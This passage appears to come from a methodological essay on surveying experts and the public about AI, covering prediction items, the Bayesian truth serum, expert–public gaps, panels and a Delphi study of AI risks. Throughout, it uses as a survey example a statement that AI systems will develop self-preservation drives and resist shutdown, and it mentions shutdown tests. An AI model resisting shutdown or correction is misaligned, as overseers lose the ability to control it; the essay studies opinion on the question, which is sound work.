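If the true share were 80 percent, a random sample of 19 would include 11 or fewer such people only about 2 percent of the time. The result depends heavily on the cut-off. At least two of the other eight respondents answered exactly 10 percent, so if Bensinger had predicted "at least 10 percent", at least 13 of the 19 would have counted. A result of 13 or fewer would occur by chance about 16 percent of the time. Also, no respondent named DeepMind as an employer, although 17 of the 44 gave no affiliation. The comparison is a fair test of Bensinger's forecast, but one person's forecast is weak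 evidence of how well safety researchers in general know their field.

For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, almost all recruited through a post on LessWrong. The three work at AE Studio, a company that does alignment research. Respondents rated statements beginning "I think" and later rated the same statements beginning "I think the community believes".

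The experts predicted one another's ratings of research directions well. They were most enthusiastic about evaluating models and interpreting their internal workings, and least enthusiastic about theoretical approaches, and they correctly expected their colleagues to agree. But they misjudged their colleagues' views on other subjects. Most did not expect AGI within five years, yet they thought the community did. They also expected colleagues to see work on AI capabilities and work on alignment as incompatible, when most did not. And they overestimated how much the community valued high intelligence over other qualities, by a factor of about 2.5.

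The difference may arise because experts can see from papers and job advertisements which research directions are popular, but form their impressions of when colleagues expect AGI mostly from conversation. People who expect AGI soon may talk about it more. Berg and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The wording of the prediction items also makes the errors hard to measure. Suppose 60 percent of researchers somewhat agree with a statement, 40 percent somewhat disagree, and everyone knows this. All of them could reasonably say they somewhat agree that "the community believes" the statement. A chart would then show 100 percent predicted agreement next to 60 percent actual agreement, although nobody had made a mistake. Asking for a percentage would have avoided this problem. However, the wording cannot explain the error about AGI, where respondents put the majority on the wrong side.

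Two of these three surveys were finished before the release of ChatGPT, and the third had questions about a five-year period that is already half over. They show that researchers can misjudge opinion in their own field, but they are too old to show which opinions researchers misjudge today.

For the self-preservation statement, organisers could ask, "Of the people who answer this survey, what percentage will agree with this statement? Leave out anyone who answers 'don't know' or 'ill-formed'." This wording specifies whose answers count, so organisers can compare the predictions directly with the result. They should ask this question after respondents give their own opinion, so that thinking about colleagues does not influence that opinion.

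### When an answer is more popular than expected

Some researchers also use prediction items to try to work out which answer is correct. Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that rewards people for honest answers even when nobody can check the truth. It gives each answer an information score, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share.

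Suppose that 60 percent of researchers agree with the self-preservation statement, but all of them expected 75 percent to agree (invented figures). The scores are

agree: ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22

disagree: ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = +0.47.

Disagreement gets the higher score because it is more common than people predicted, even though it is still the minority view.

Each person also gets a score for the accuracy of her prediction. Here the score is 0.6 × ln(0.75 ÷ 0.60) + 0.4 × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.40), or about −0.05. A perfect prediction scores 0, the maximum, so people have no reason to distort their predictions.

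The method encourages honest answers because people's own views affect what they expect others to think. A researcher who disagrees with the statement can count herself as one example of disagreement, so she should expect disagreement to be more common than a colleague who agrees would expect. She should also think the group will probably underestimate how many people share her opinion, so she can expect the best score by stating it truthfully. This holds only if she thinks the others are also answering honestly.

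The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec developed with colleagues, goes further and selects the answer that is more common than predicted. In this example it selects "disagree", against the majority. The reasoning is easier to see with a question of fact. Many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect many others to make this mistake. As a result, the correct answer is more popular than the group predicted.

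The rule can work for the self-preservation statement under certain assumptions. Suppose everyone knows that 90 percent of researchers would agree with the statement if it were true, and 60 percent would agree even if it were false, because the argument for it is persuasive either way. Suppose also that everyone starts with odds of 4 to 3 that it is true.

A researcher who agrees multiplies these odds by 90 ÷ 60, which gives 2 to 1, or a probability of two-thirds. She expects (2/3 × 90) + (1/3 × 60), or 80 percent, of her colleagues to agree. A researcher who disagrees multiplies the odds by 10 ÷ 40, which gives 1 to 3, and expects 67.5 percent to agree. If the statement is false, 60 percent of researchers agree, so the average prediction is (0.6 × 80) + (0.4 × 67.5), or 75 percent.

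All predictions must lie between 60 and 90 percent, because everyone knows that those are the only two possibilities. If the statement is false, actual agreement is 60 percent and falls below the predictions. If it is true, actual agreement is 90 percent and exceeds them. The surprisingly popular answer is therefore always correct in this example. (When predictions differ, as they do here, the truth serum uses their geometric mean, which changes the score for disagreement from +0.47 to +0.50.)

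This result depends on five assumptions:

- Everyone starts with the same odds and knows how many people would agree in each case.
- More people would agree if the statement were true than if it were false.
- People update their beliefs correctly and report them honestly.
- There are enough respondents that the result is not due to chance.
- The statement is either true or false, and everyone understands it the same way.

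The first two are very doubtful for advanced AI. Nobody knows what percentage of today's researchers would agree if self-preservation drives were going to emerge, because their opinions depend on evidence from present systems, which may not resemble future ones. Respondents could also expect 75 percent agreement for a reason unrelated to the truth. If a few famous researchers often warn about these drives, people may overestimate how many colleagues agree with them. Disagreement would then be surprisingly popular whether or not the famous researchers were right.

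The NLP survey suggests another problem. When people who don't know their colleagues' opinions guess near 50 percent, a view with a clear majority will usually be more popular than predicted. The rule would select the majority answer for all five statements in the table above, so it would add nothing to a simple vote.

Organisers can check how often the rule picks the correct answer to questions about state capitals, but they may never be able to do so for a statement about AI systems that nobody has built. A good record on checkable questions would not show that the rule works for such statements, since it could succeed where some respondents already know the answer and fail where nobody does. Information scores may still help organisers choose whom to ask, though even a skilled forecaster can be wrong about the self-preservation statement. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include "intersubjective"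 measures, which compare a person's answers with other people's, among five types of measure for identifying skilled forecasters when questions may take many years to resolve.

### Mistaking a share of votes for a probability

A prediction item can also ask what people will say years from now. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) what share of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 when asked about AI progress, and the average answer was 23 percent. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress until the institute corrected the text.

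The two quantities can differ greatly. Let p be the probability that an expert gives to rapid progress, a the share of panellists she expects to choose "rapid" if it happens, and b the share she expects to choose it if it does not. The share she expects overall is

pa + (1 − p)b.

The four experts in this invented panel would all answer 23 percent.

| Expert | Probability of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it does not | Expected share |
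|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| David | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| Elif | 0% | – | 23% | 23% |
| Frank | 50% | 40% | 6% | 23% |

Only Clara's answer equals her probability, because she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. Frank thinks rapid progress is as likely as not but expects most panellists to deny it even if it happens. Nobody could work out these four probabilities from the answers alone.

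The best answer also depends on how the organisers score it. If they penalise the square of the error, David should answer 23 percent, his average expectation. If they penalise the size of the error, he should answer 20 percent, because he is 95 percent sure that the share will be exactly that. Most respondents are unlikely to do this calculation during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel has said that he misread the question, which correcting the report could not fix.

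The institute had a good reason to ask about the panel. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panellists' answers and score the forecasts. However, this doesn't justify leaving out the direct question about AI progress.

A newer question is clearer but still asks about the panel's opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80 percent, which is a real probability. The text describes the question accurately, but the heading says that most experts expect AGI itself before 2100. Someone like Frank could be confident that AGI will exist and still doubt that most of the panel will agree that it does.

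Organisers could ask three questions to learn both what experts expect and what they think the panel will say: how likely the rapid scenario is, what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" if it happened, and what percentage would choose it if it did not. Headlines about AI progress should use the first answer. The formula above combines all three answers into an expected share of panellists choosing "rapid", which the organisers can compare with the panel's actual answers in 2030.

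## Comparing expert judgement with public opinion

Experts can agree with one another and still know no more about a question than anyone else, because they follow the same news and hear the same arguments as the public. Survey organisers can ask both groups the same questions to find out what expertise adds. Differences between their answers are fairly easy to measure, but organisers cannot tell from them how much is due to expertise, or whether the experts formed their opinions independently of public debate. The two groups could give similar answers because experts have absorbed public opinion or because the public has listened to experts. If the answers differ widely, the experts may know more, or the difference may arise only because they are richer, mostly male and earn their living from AI.

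The comparison needs a sample of the general public. CaML's polls can't provide one, because the forum users who vote in them belong to a community with a strong interest in AI risk.

### AI researchers and the UK public

O'Donovan and colleagues took some of their questions from earlier surveys of the UK public so that they could compare the answers.

| Answer | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
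| The benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| The risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

The first two rows leave out 4 percent of researchers and 15 percent of the public, who presumably did not know or did not answer. If the percentages are recalculated without these people, the favourable shares are 91 and 67 percent, and the gap falls from 30 points to 24. About a fifth of the gap therefore comes from the public more often giving no opinion.

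The two groups were much closer on harms. Both chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the top three ways AI could harm people's lives. They first differed in fourth place, where the public chose worse customer service and researchers chose reduced social interaction. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected markedly different opinions and call the agreement surprising.

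Some of that convergence may come from the format. Respondents picked harms from a list written for the public survey, so researchers could not choose a harm missing from it. When the same researchers described their single greatest worry in their own words, 8.8 percent mentioned misinformation, but only 4 percent mentioned privacy and 1.1 percent training data. Many researchers may consider the use of data without consent a serious harm but not their greatest worry.

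The samples also differ in country and date. The researchers worked in at least 92 countries and answered in June and July 2024, while the Office for National Statistics, the UK's statistics agency, surveyed the UK public in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between UK-based researchers and the rest on any major issue. They did not check the effect of the date, and they warn against reading the comparisons too precisely. Nonresponse could matter more than country or date. If researchers with a favourable view were twice as likely to answer as the others, the true share of researchers with that view would be 77 percent, and the gap with the public would be 20 points.

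Researchers and the UK public, surveyed separately, had similar views on whether AI companies should need explicit permission to train models on people's text or images. Among people with an opinion, about 49 percent of academic researchers, 45 percent of industry researchers and 49 percent of the public thought they should. With "don't know" answers included, the figures are 47, 43 and 37 percent. The public's figure falls most because 25 percent of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5 percent of researchers.

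### Ambivalent scientists and a doubtful public

A question about the balance of risks and benefits cannot distinguish someone who expects a lot of both from someone who expects little of either. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) avoided this problem in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* by using latent profile analysis, which groups people by their pattern of answers to many questions. O'Donovan and colleagues report the share of people in each group.

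| Profile | Expected benefits | Expected risks | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High | High | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | Medium | Medium | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | High | Low | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | Low | High | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | Low | Low | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The most common view among scientists is that both benefits and risks are high. Many of the 87 percent in O'Donovan's survey may hold that view too, since the figure includes people who think that benefits and risks balance.

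In an earlier version of the research, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) reported average ratings from US scientists and the US public of the likelihood of five benefits and five risks, on a seven-point scale. Scientists rated a stronger economy at 5.2, while the public rated it at 3.7. The two groups rated the risk that AI would give some people too much power almost equally, at 5.2 and 5.1. As in O'Donovan's survey, they disagreed almost entirely about benefits. On average, scientists rated the benefits 0.9 points higher than the public did, while the average ratings of the risks differed by only 0.02.

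Both groups lived in the United States, but Bao surveyed the scientists in March and April 2022, about two years after the public survey. *Whose AI?*, by Bao, Krause and colleagues, had already grouped the 2,700 adults in the public survey by the risks and benefits they expected from AI. Both surveys took place before the release of ChatGPT, so they can't show what either group thinks now.

The shares in each profile also depend on how the researchers sort people. In the thesis, Bao sorted scientists and the public separately, and 29 percent of the public were ambivalent, compared with 21.2 percent in the later article. Sceptics made up 21 percent of scientists in the thesis and 9.5 percent in the article, although both used the same survey of scientists. The average ratings don't depend on the sorting, so they are better evidence of the size of the gap.

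### Pew's comparison in one country

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) avoided mismatches in country and date between its expert and public samples. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States between August and October 2024. The experts had written papers for, or presented at, at least one of 21 conferences on subjects including AI research, business, policy and ethics.

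| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
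| Worried more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |

Experts and the public again agree on several harms but disagree about the overall effect. They also disagree about job losses, which the public is much more worried about.

Pew weighted its public sample to match the US population but left the experts unweighted, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession. The gap between experts and the public therefore depends partly on the share of men in the expert sample. Sixty-three percent of male experts expected a positive effect, compared with 36 percent of female experts. With equal numbers of men and women, the expert figure would have been about 50 percent instead of 56, and the gap would have been 33 points instead of 39.

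The public may also be more worried than experts about extreme risks, which is the opposite of what people expect. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a study in which US voters and AI experts both favoured regulation, but voters rated risks to society as a whole as more likely and more damaging than experts did.

Public concern in the United States barely changed over the following year. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key Findings About How Americans View Artificial Intelligence*, report that in June 2025 half of US adults were more concerned than excited and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Measuring the current gap between experts and the public would also require newer answers from experts.

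### When the same words mean different things

Experts and the public can interpret the same question differently. Pew asked experts how often people in the United States interact with AI, and 79 percent said at least several times a day. Only 27 percent of the public said they did so themselves. Experts probably count software that ranks social media posts or filters spam, while other people may count only what they recognise as AI. If so, the two groups also had different technologies in mind when they answered questions about "AI in daily life".

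Survey results can change when the question names a specific technology. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) cites a survey in which 63 percent of the UK public considered language models beneficial, although 47 percent were also concerned about them. These results suggest that the public sees some good in AI, but the question and the date differ from those of the 2023 survey, so the change of subject may not fully explain the difference.

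General statements also make the comparison harder. *Generics in science communication* (2026) describes how laypeople and scientists differ in interpreting claims such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which do not specify how many people they apply to. The self-preservation statement in Field's survey has the same form, so experts and the public may disagree about how many systems it covers.

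Comparing the average answers of experts and the public could be misleading if statements meant to measure one attitude do not fit together among the experts. Organisers can check for this in any survey. In several surveys of the public, three statements about deference to scientists had formed a reliable scale, meaning that people who agreed with one tended to agree with the others. Among AI scientists in Bao's data, the scale's reliability (Cronbach's alpha) was only 0.48, where 1 is perfect. For three statements with similar variation, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.24. A scientist might believe that scientists should be free to work without consulting the public and still doubt that they know what is best for it. Bao also dropped two of the ten statements about AI's effects because, among scientists, they did not fit clearly with either the risks or the benefits.

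Organisers can test whether experts and the public differ partly because they have different ideas of what AI is by giving a random half of each group a definition. In an invented example, 85 percent of experts and 55 percent of the public view AI favourably without the definition, compared with 80 and 65 percent with it. The gap falls from 30 points to 15, so half of it came from different ideas of what AI is. With 500 people in each of the four groups, the 15-point change would be almost four times its standard error.

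Another test is to have experts and the public judge the same case. The organisers could describe a hospital AI system that finds tumours earlier but sends one patient in 500 for an unnecessary operation, and ask whether its benefits outweigh its risks. If the two groups agree about this system but disagree about "AI" in general, they probably have different systems in mind. If they disagree about this system too, they weigh the same facts differently, or one group doubts the description.

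Many specific questions also work better than one broad one, because organisers can see which developments divide experts and the public. PsyPost's *experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* describes a survey in which each participant rated a random selection from 71 possible developments over the next decade, ranging from algorithms that tutor students to machines that destroy humanity.

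### How Caplan adjusted for background

Even if both groups understand the questions the same way, experts differ from the public in more than expertise. The economist Bryan Caplan faced this problem when he studied why economists and other Americans disagree about the economy. In *What Makes People Think like Economists?* (2001), he used a 1996 telephone survey in which 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists with doctorates answered the same questions.

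He combined the two samples and estimated a separate model for each of 37 questions. Each model predicts a person's answer from her education, sex, income, political party, ideology, age, race and job security, from how her family's income had changed and would change, and from whether she is an economist. He used an ordered logit, which suits answers with ordered steps. For each step j on the answer scale, the model has the form

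ln(odds of answering above step j) = aⱼ + b₁ × education + b₂ × male + … + g × economist.

The coefficient g measures the difference between economists' answers and other people's after controlling for the other characteristics. If g were zero, an economist and a member of the public with the same background would tend to answer alike.

In *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics*, Caplan (2002) found a statistically significant difference between economists and the public on 31 of the 37 questions. More education moved the public towards the economists' answers on 19 of the 31 and away from them on two. Higher income did not make people think like economists, and conservatives were about as likely to be further from economists as closer to them. Caplan also rejects economists' self-interest as a full explanation for the disagreement.

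Two questions from the 2001 paper show how the calculation works.

| Predicted share | High taxes are a major reason the economy is not doing better | Supply and demand explain the rise in petrol prices |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public with average characteristics | 61.9% | 22.6% |
| The same person with postgraduate education | 44.3% | 30.6% |
| Economist with the public's average characteristics | 40.3% | 80.8% |
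| Economist with postgraduate education, otherwise average (calculated) | 25% | 86% |

The last row adds the education effect to the economist effect on the log-odds scale. Education accounts for about 18 of the 37 points between the top and bottom rows on taxes, but only 8 of about 64 on petrol prices. A well-educated public would therefore be much closer to economists on taxes but would still disagree with them about petrol prices.

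The third row describes an economist with the public's average education, roughly a vocational qualification or some college, but every economist in the sample had postgraduate education. The model can still produce a figure because it assumes that education has the same effect at every level and in both groups. Comparing economists with members of the public who have postgraduate education relies less on that assumption, so organisers should recruit enough well-educated members of the public to make the comparison directly.

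Experts and the public can also differ when the two groups are closely matched. The economics blog post *why we cannot have nice things* (2013) describes a later study that compared economists with members of the public who were Democrats and had high trust in markets. The two groups still differed by an average of 30 percentage points. The differences were larger on questions where economists agreed more strongly, so the public was not simply taking one side of a dispute among economists.

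### The 30-point gap with a matched public

Organisers can apply the same approach to O'Donovan's comparison, in which 87 percent of researchers and 57 percent of the public had a favourable view. Ninety-three percent of the researchers had a postgraduate degree, and about 82 percent of those who gave their sex as male or female were men. Suppose organisers survey 2,000 members of the public and get the answers below. These answers are invented, and the researchers' shares assume that men and women were equally likely to have a postgraduate degree.

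| Group | Share of the public | Share of researchers | Public with a favourable view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a postgraduate degree | 10% | 76% | 78% |
| Women with a postgraduate degree | 10% | 17% | 72% |
| Men without one | 40% | 6% | 58% |
| Women without one | 40% | 1% | 47% |

Weighted by the public's own shares, the last column averages 57 percent. Weighted by the researchers' shares, it averages

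(0.76 × 78) + (0.17 × 72) + (0.06 × 58) + (0.01 × 47) = 75 percent.

A public with the same education and sex ratio as the researchers would therefore be 12 points less favourable than the researchers, instead of 30. If dividing the groups further by income and ideology raised the public's adjusted figure from 75 to 77 percent, the gap would shrink to 10 points, and background would account for 20 of the original 30 points.

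The matched figure of 75 percent has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, twice that of the original 57 percent, because three-quarters of the weight in the table falls on 200 men with postgraduate degrees. The split between characteristics is also somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on the order of adjustment. Sex explains 2 points if the organisers adjust for it after education, and 3 if they adjust for it first. The total for both characteristics is the same in either order.

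### What the remaining 10 points contain

Adjusting for education, sex, income and ideology cannot show whether the remaining gap is an effect of expertise. Training, self-selection and financial interest could each explain all of it. People who already liked technology are more likely to study AI, and people whose salary, grants or shares depend on AI have a reason to think well of it.

Adjusting for income does not control for financial interest, because an AI researcher and a surgeon may earn the same but stand to gain different amounts from AI. It may also hide some of the effect of financial interest, since high pay is one of the benefits of joining the field. Similarly, adjusting for education removes part of the expertise the organisers wanted to measure if the matched public includes many people with computer science degrees.

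Experts' opinions may depend partly on who employs them. In Pew's survey, 60 percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts at private companies. The two groups had similar confidence in government. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers at companies were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Financial interest would explain both results, but so would the fact that people who distrust technology companies tend not to work for them. Employees may also know about safeguards that outsiders can't see.

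Following people over time would separate some of these causes. Suppose that, after the same adjustments, the share with a favourable view is 77 percent among the matched public, 83 percent among new doctoral students in AI, 85 percent among the same students when they finish and 87 percent among working researchers (all invented figures). Six points of the 10-point gap between the public and researchers existed before training began, so they reflect who chose the field. Two more appeared during training and two afterwards. The organisers would also need to follow doctoral students in another subject, because general opinion may shift over those years, and check whether the students who dropped out were the doubtful ones.

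### Do experts know more or repeat the news?

Adjusting for background compares experts with other people but does not show where the experts got their opinions. Organisers could ask experts whether their views came from the news, but people often misreport the causes of their beliefs, so patterns in the answers are a better guide.

If experts rely on technical knowledge, their answers should vary with how much of the relevant research they know. Organisers could ask researchers ten factual questions about published shutdown tests and ten about recent AI news, then compare their scores on each set with their credence in the self-preservation statement. If credence varied more with the news scores, the researchers would seem to be following the news.

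| Average credence | Know little about recent news | Know a lot about recent news |
|---|---|---|
| Know little about shutdown tests | 45% | 60% |
| Know a lot about shutdown tests | 46% | 61% |

Knowledge of the tests is associated with a difference of one point, and knowledge of the news with a difference of 15 points. A larger difference for the tests than for the news would suggest that researchers rely on the tests, although people who already believe the statement may also be more likely to read about the tests.

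Bao found some signs of this pattern among 2,199 US scientists. Those who paid more attention to political news saw more risk from AI. Attention one standard deviation higher was associated with a risk rating about 0.2 points higher on the seven-point scale. Attention to political and science news together explained an additional 3.5 percent of the variation in perceived risk, while the scientists' research fields and collaborations explained an additional 0.7 percent. Political and other values explained 4.6 percent.

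These figures do not prove that the scientists were repeating the news. Worried scientists may follow politics more closely, and Bao entered the professional factors last, so any influence they shared with news or values was attributed to news or values. The survey's risks included inequality, threats to liberty and job losses, and on these, political news may contain better evidence than a machine-learning journal. A scientist's field is also a poor measure of how much she knows about AI's effects. Repeating the analysis with a technical item, such as the self-preservation statement, would be a fairer test.

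Surveys can also compare specialists with other researchers. If specialists draw on special knowledge, they should differ from the others on their own subject but not on unrelated ones. Suppose that people who run shutdown tests give the self-preservation statement an average credence of 65 percent, and other researchers give it 50 percent. On a statement that AI will reduce wages, the specialists average 40 percent and the others 38 percent. The gap is 15 points on the specialists' own subject and only 2 points on wages, so special knowledge is a plausible explanation. If the specialists were also 15 points higher on wages, the explanation would probably be that they are more pessimistic about AI in general.

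Field's results are inconclusive on this test because all nine of his statements were about AI risk and very few safety researchers seem to have rated them. But those few differed from academics much more on the broad judgement that catastrophic risks are overstated than on the technical claim about self-preservation drives, as one would expect if general outlook mattered more than specialised knowledge.

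Pew's experts were less worried than the public about jobs overall, but 62 percent of them expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public. The public was more likely to expect losses for musicians, teachers and doctors. General optimism about AI would have made the experts less worried about every occupation, so they must have judged the occupations separately. They may have had a better idea of which tasks machines would learn to do, but forecasting jobs also requires knowledge of employers and regulation, which many AI experts lack.

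Timing provides the most direct evidence. Each month, organisers could survey a new random sample of 200 researchers. People who have not seen the answers would record how many news stories covered AI systems resisting shutdown, and when laboratories published new tests. The organisers could then estimate

change in average credence = a + b × change in news coverage + c × new evidence.

If b is clearly positive and c is close to zero, researchers' opinions follow news coverage. Suppose a famous researcher resigns in March with a warning about uncontrollable AI. Coverage triples, but nobody publishes a new test, and the average credence rises from 50 to 59 percent. In June a laboratory publishes a careful test that gets little coverage, and the average stays at 59. If individual credences have a standard deviation of 30 points, the March increase is three times its standard error. Organisers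 would need several such events to conclude this, because something else could have caused the change in any single month.

They would also have to decide in advance what counts as evidence. The researcher who resigned might have seen results that her company had not published, and her colleagues would then be right to take the warning seriously. The same event is also often both news and evidence. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by AI Impacts, in which the forecast date for machines that could do every task moved 13 years earlier. It was the biggest AI story in years and also demonstrated what the technology could do, so the surveys cannot show whether the coverage or the demonstration changed researchers' minds.

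Some evidence suggests that researchers do not simply adopt the concerns that get the most attention. O'Donovan and colleagues note that existential risk is prominent in media and policy, yet only 3 percent of their respondents named it as their greatest worry. However, the researchers and the public chose the same three leading harms, all of which had received plenty of coverage. The two groups may have learned about those harms from the same news, or observed the same events independently.

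Organisers could put the self-preservation statement to the public, AI researchers in general, and people who run shutdown tests. If AI researchers in general gave the same answers as a matched sample of the public, while the shutdown specialists differed from both, surveying AI researchers in general about this statement would add little to an opinion poll. This is a real possibility because most respondents to Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the main theory behind the statement.

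### Public ignorance, or values and experience that experts lack

People who accept that experts and the public disagree draw opposite conclusions from the disagreement. In an essay for the Mercatus Center, Caplan writes that the natural inference from the economists' survey is that economic illiteracy is widespread. His finding that education moves people towards economists' answers supports that reading. Replying to critics who doubted the size of the gap between economists and the public, Caplan argues that it is much bigger than the gap between the American public's far left and far right.

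The corresponding argument about AI is that the public has little experience with the technology it is judging. In Pew's 2024 survey, a third of US adults had used a chatbot, compared with 98 percent of the experts. People who have never used a chatbot can easily underestimate what it can do. In the surveys by Bao and O'Donovan, the gap between experts and the public was mainly about benefits.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that scientists and policymakers often blame public mistrust on ignorance, although social research has found this explanation flawed. In their view, people outside the field may care about different things or have experience that experts lack. Pew's results are one reason to take the objection seriously. Seventy-six percent of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. Both groups could be right about their own lives, so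 they could hold different opinions of AI without either being mistaken.

The difference between male and female experts supports the same conclusion. Men were 27 points more likely than women to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country. Since both groups work on AI, ignorance of the technology is unlikely to explain the difference, though men and women may specialise in different parts of the field.

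Some public mistrust matches what scientists say. According to *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, US adults viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. The scientists Bao surveyed largely agreed that AI applications will have such consequences, averaging 4.3 on a five-point scale. They averaged only 2.1 on whether society is prepared for AI's effects.

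An experiment could measure how much each explanation contributes to the 30-point gap. Organisers would give a random half of the public respondents a short summary of what AI systems can do, and a random half of the experts accounts by people who lost their jobs to AI or were wrongly refused a service by it. If the summary raised the public's favourable share from 57 to 67 percent, missing information would explain about 10 points of the gap. If the accounts lowered the experts' share from 87 to 80 percent, missing experience would explain about 7. Supporters and critics of AI would have to approve both texts beforehand, because a one-sided selection of true facts can also change people's minds.

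The reasons experts and the public disagree will vary between items. Missing information matters most for technical items such as the self-preservation statement, but whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks also depends on who gets the benefits, who bears the risks and how much each matters. Organisers can separate factual judgements from value judgements by asking how likely each outcome is and then how good or bad it would be. If experts and the public agree on the likelihoods but not on the values, teaching the public more about AI is unlikely to reduce the disagreement.

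## Repeating the survey and checking the answers against events

Comparing experts with the public shows how their opinions differ, but organisers have to repeat the survey to see how fast either group is changing its mind. They also have to wait for events that prove some of the answers right or wrong before they can tell whose forecasts are more accurate.

### Fresh samples and fixed panels

For a second round, organisers can draw a fresh sample from the same population to track the views of the whole field, including researchers who have only just joined it. If they survey the same people again, as a fixed panel, they can see who changed their minds.

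Suppose 51 of 100 researchers agree with the self-preservation statement one year and 57 of 100 agree the next (invented figures). If the same people answered both times, the organisers might find that 45 agreed in both years, 6 stopped agreeing and 12 started, so 18 people changed their answers although the total rose by only 6. If the organisers surveyed a separate sample each year, they would see only the rise. It could occur without anyone changing their mind if newcomers to the field were more worried than the people who left.

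A panel also measures change more precisely. In this example the rise has a standard error of 4.2 points for the panel and 7.0 points for two separate samples. For an average answer with variance σ², the variance of the change between two fresh samples of n people is 2σ² ÷ n. For a panel it is

2σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ n,

where ρ is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. If ρ is 0.8, a panel of 100 measures the change as precisely as two fresh samples of 500.

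Surveying the same people twice shows how individual forecasts change, while surveying two different samples shows only how the overall results change. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how much AI will affect society by 2040. They answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' mean rose only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06. But of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15 percent raised their forecasts by more than one point and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than one point.

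Panel members drop out, and a panel leaves out anyone who joined the field after the first round. Members who answer questions about AI every month may also read more about it than their colleagues do. Organisers can reduce these problems by replacing part of the panel each round. If new and long-standing members give similar answers, the repeated questions probably have not changed anyone's opinion much.

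### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Organisers of a Delphi study also survey the same people again, but first show them how everyone answered. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries through invitations, referrals, professional networks and a self-nomination form. Each had at least two years of relevant work experience or three substantial research contributions.

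In the first round, in September 2025, the experts rated 24 risks and could give written reasons. In October they saw histograms of the ratings and their colleagues' anonymous comments, along with summaries, and could revise their answers. They did the same in November with the October results. The questionnaire already contained each person's earlier answers, so keeping them took no effort. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

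For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause within five years. They did this once for a future without additional AI safeguards ("business as usual") and once for a future with "pragmatic", cost-effective ones. The highest level of harm, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or a comparable intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy.

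| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Mean probability of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | About 17% (calculated) | – | 9% |
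| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Without additional safeguards, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a mean probability of catastrophe of at least 10 percent. With safeguards, five risks remained above 10 percent and all 24 remained at 5 percent or more. The five were the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The study did not specify the safeguards, so experts may have had different policies in mind.

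The ranking partly reflects who rated each risk, because experts gave these estimates only for risks on which they claimed expertise. The 12 percent estimate for environmental harm with safeguards comes from the 34 experts who chose that risk, while 125 rated the risk of AI pursuing its own goals. When all 272 experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was twentieth by severity.

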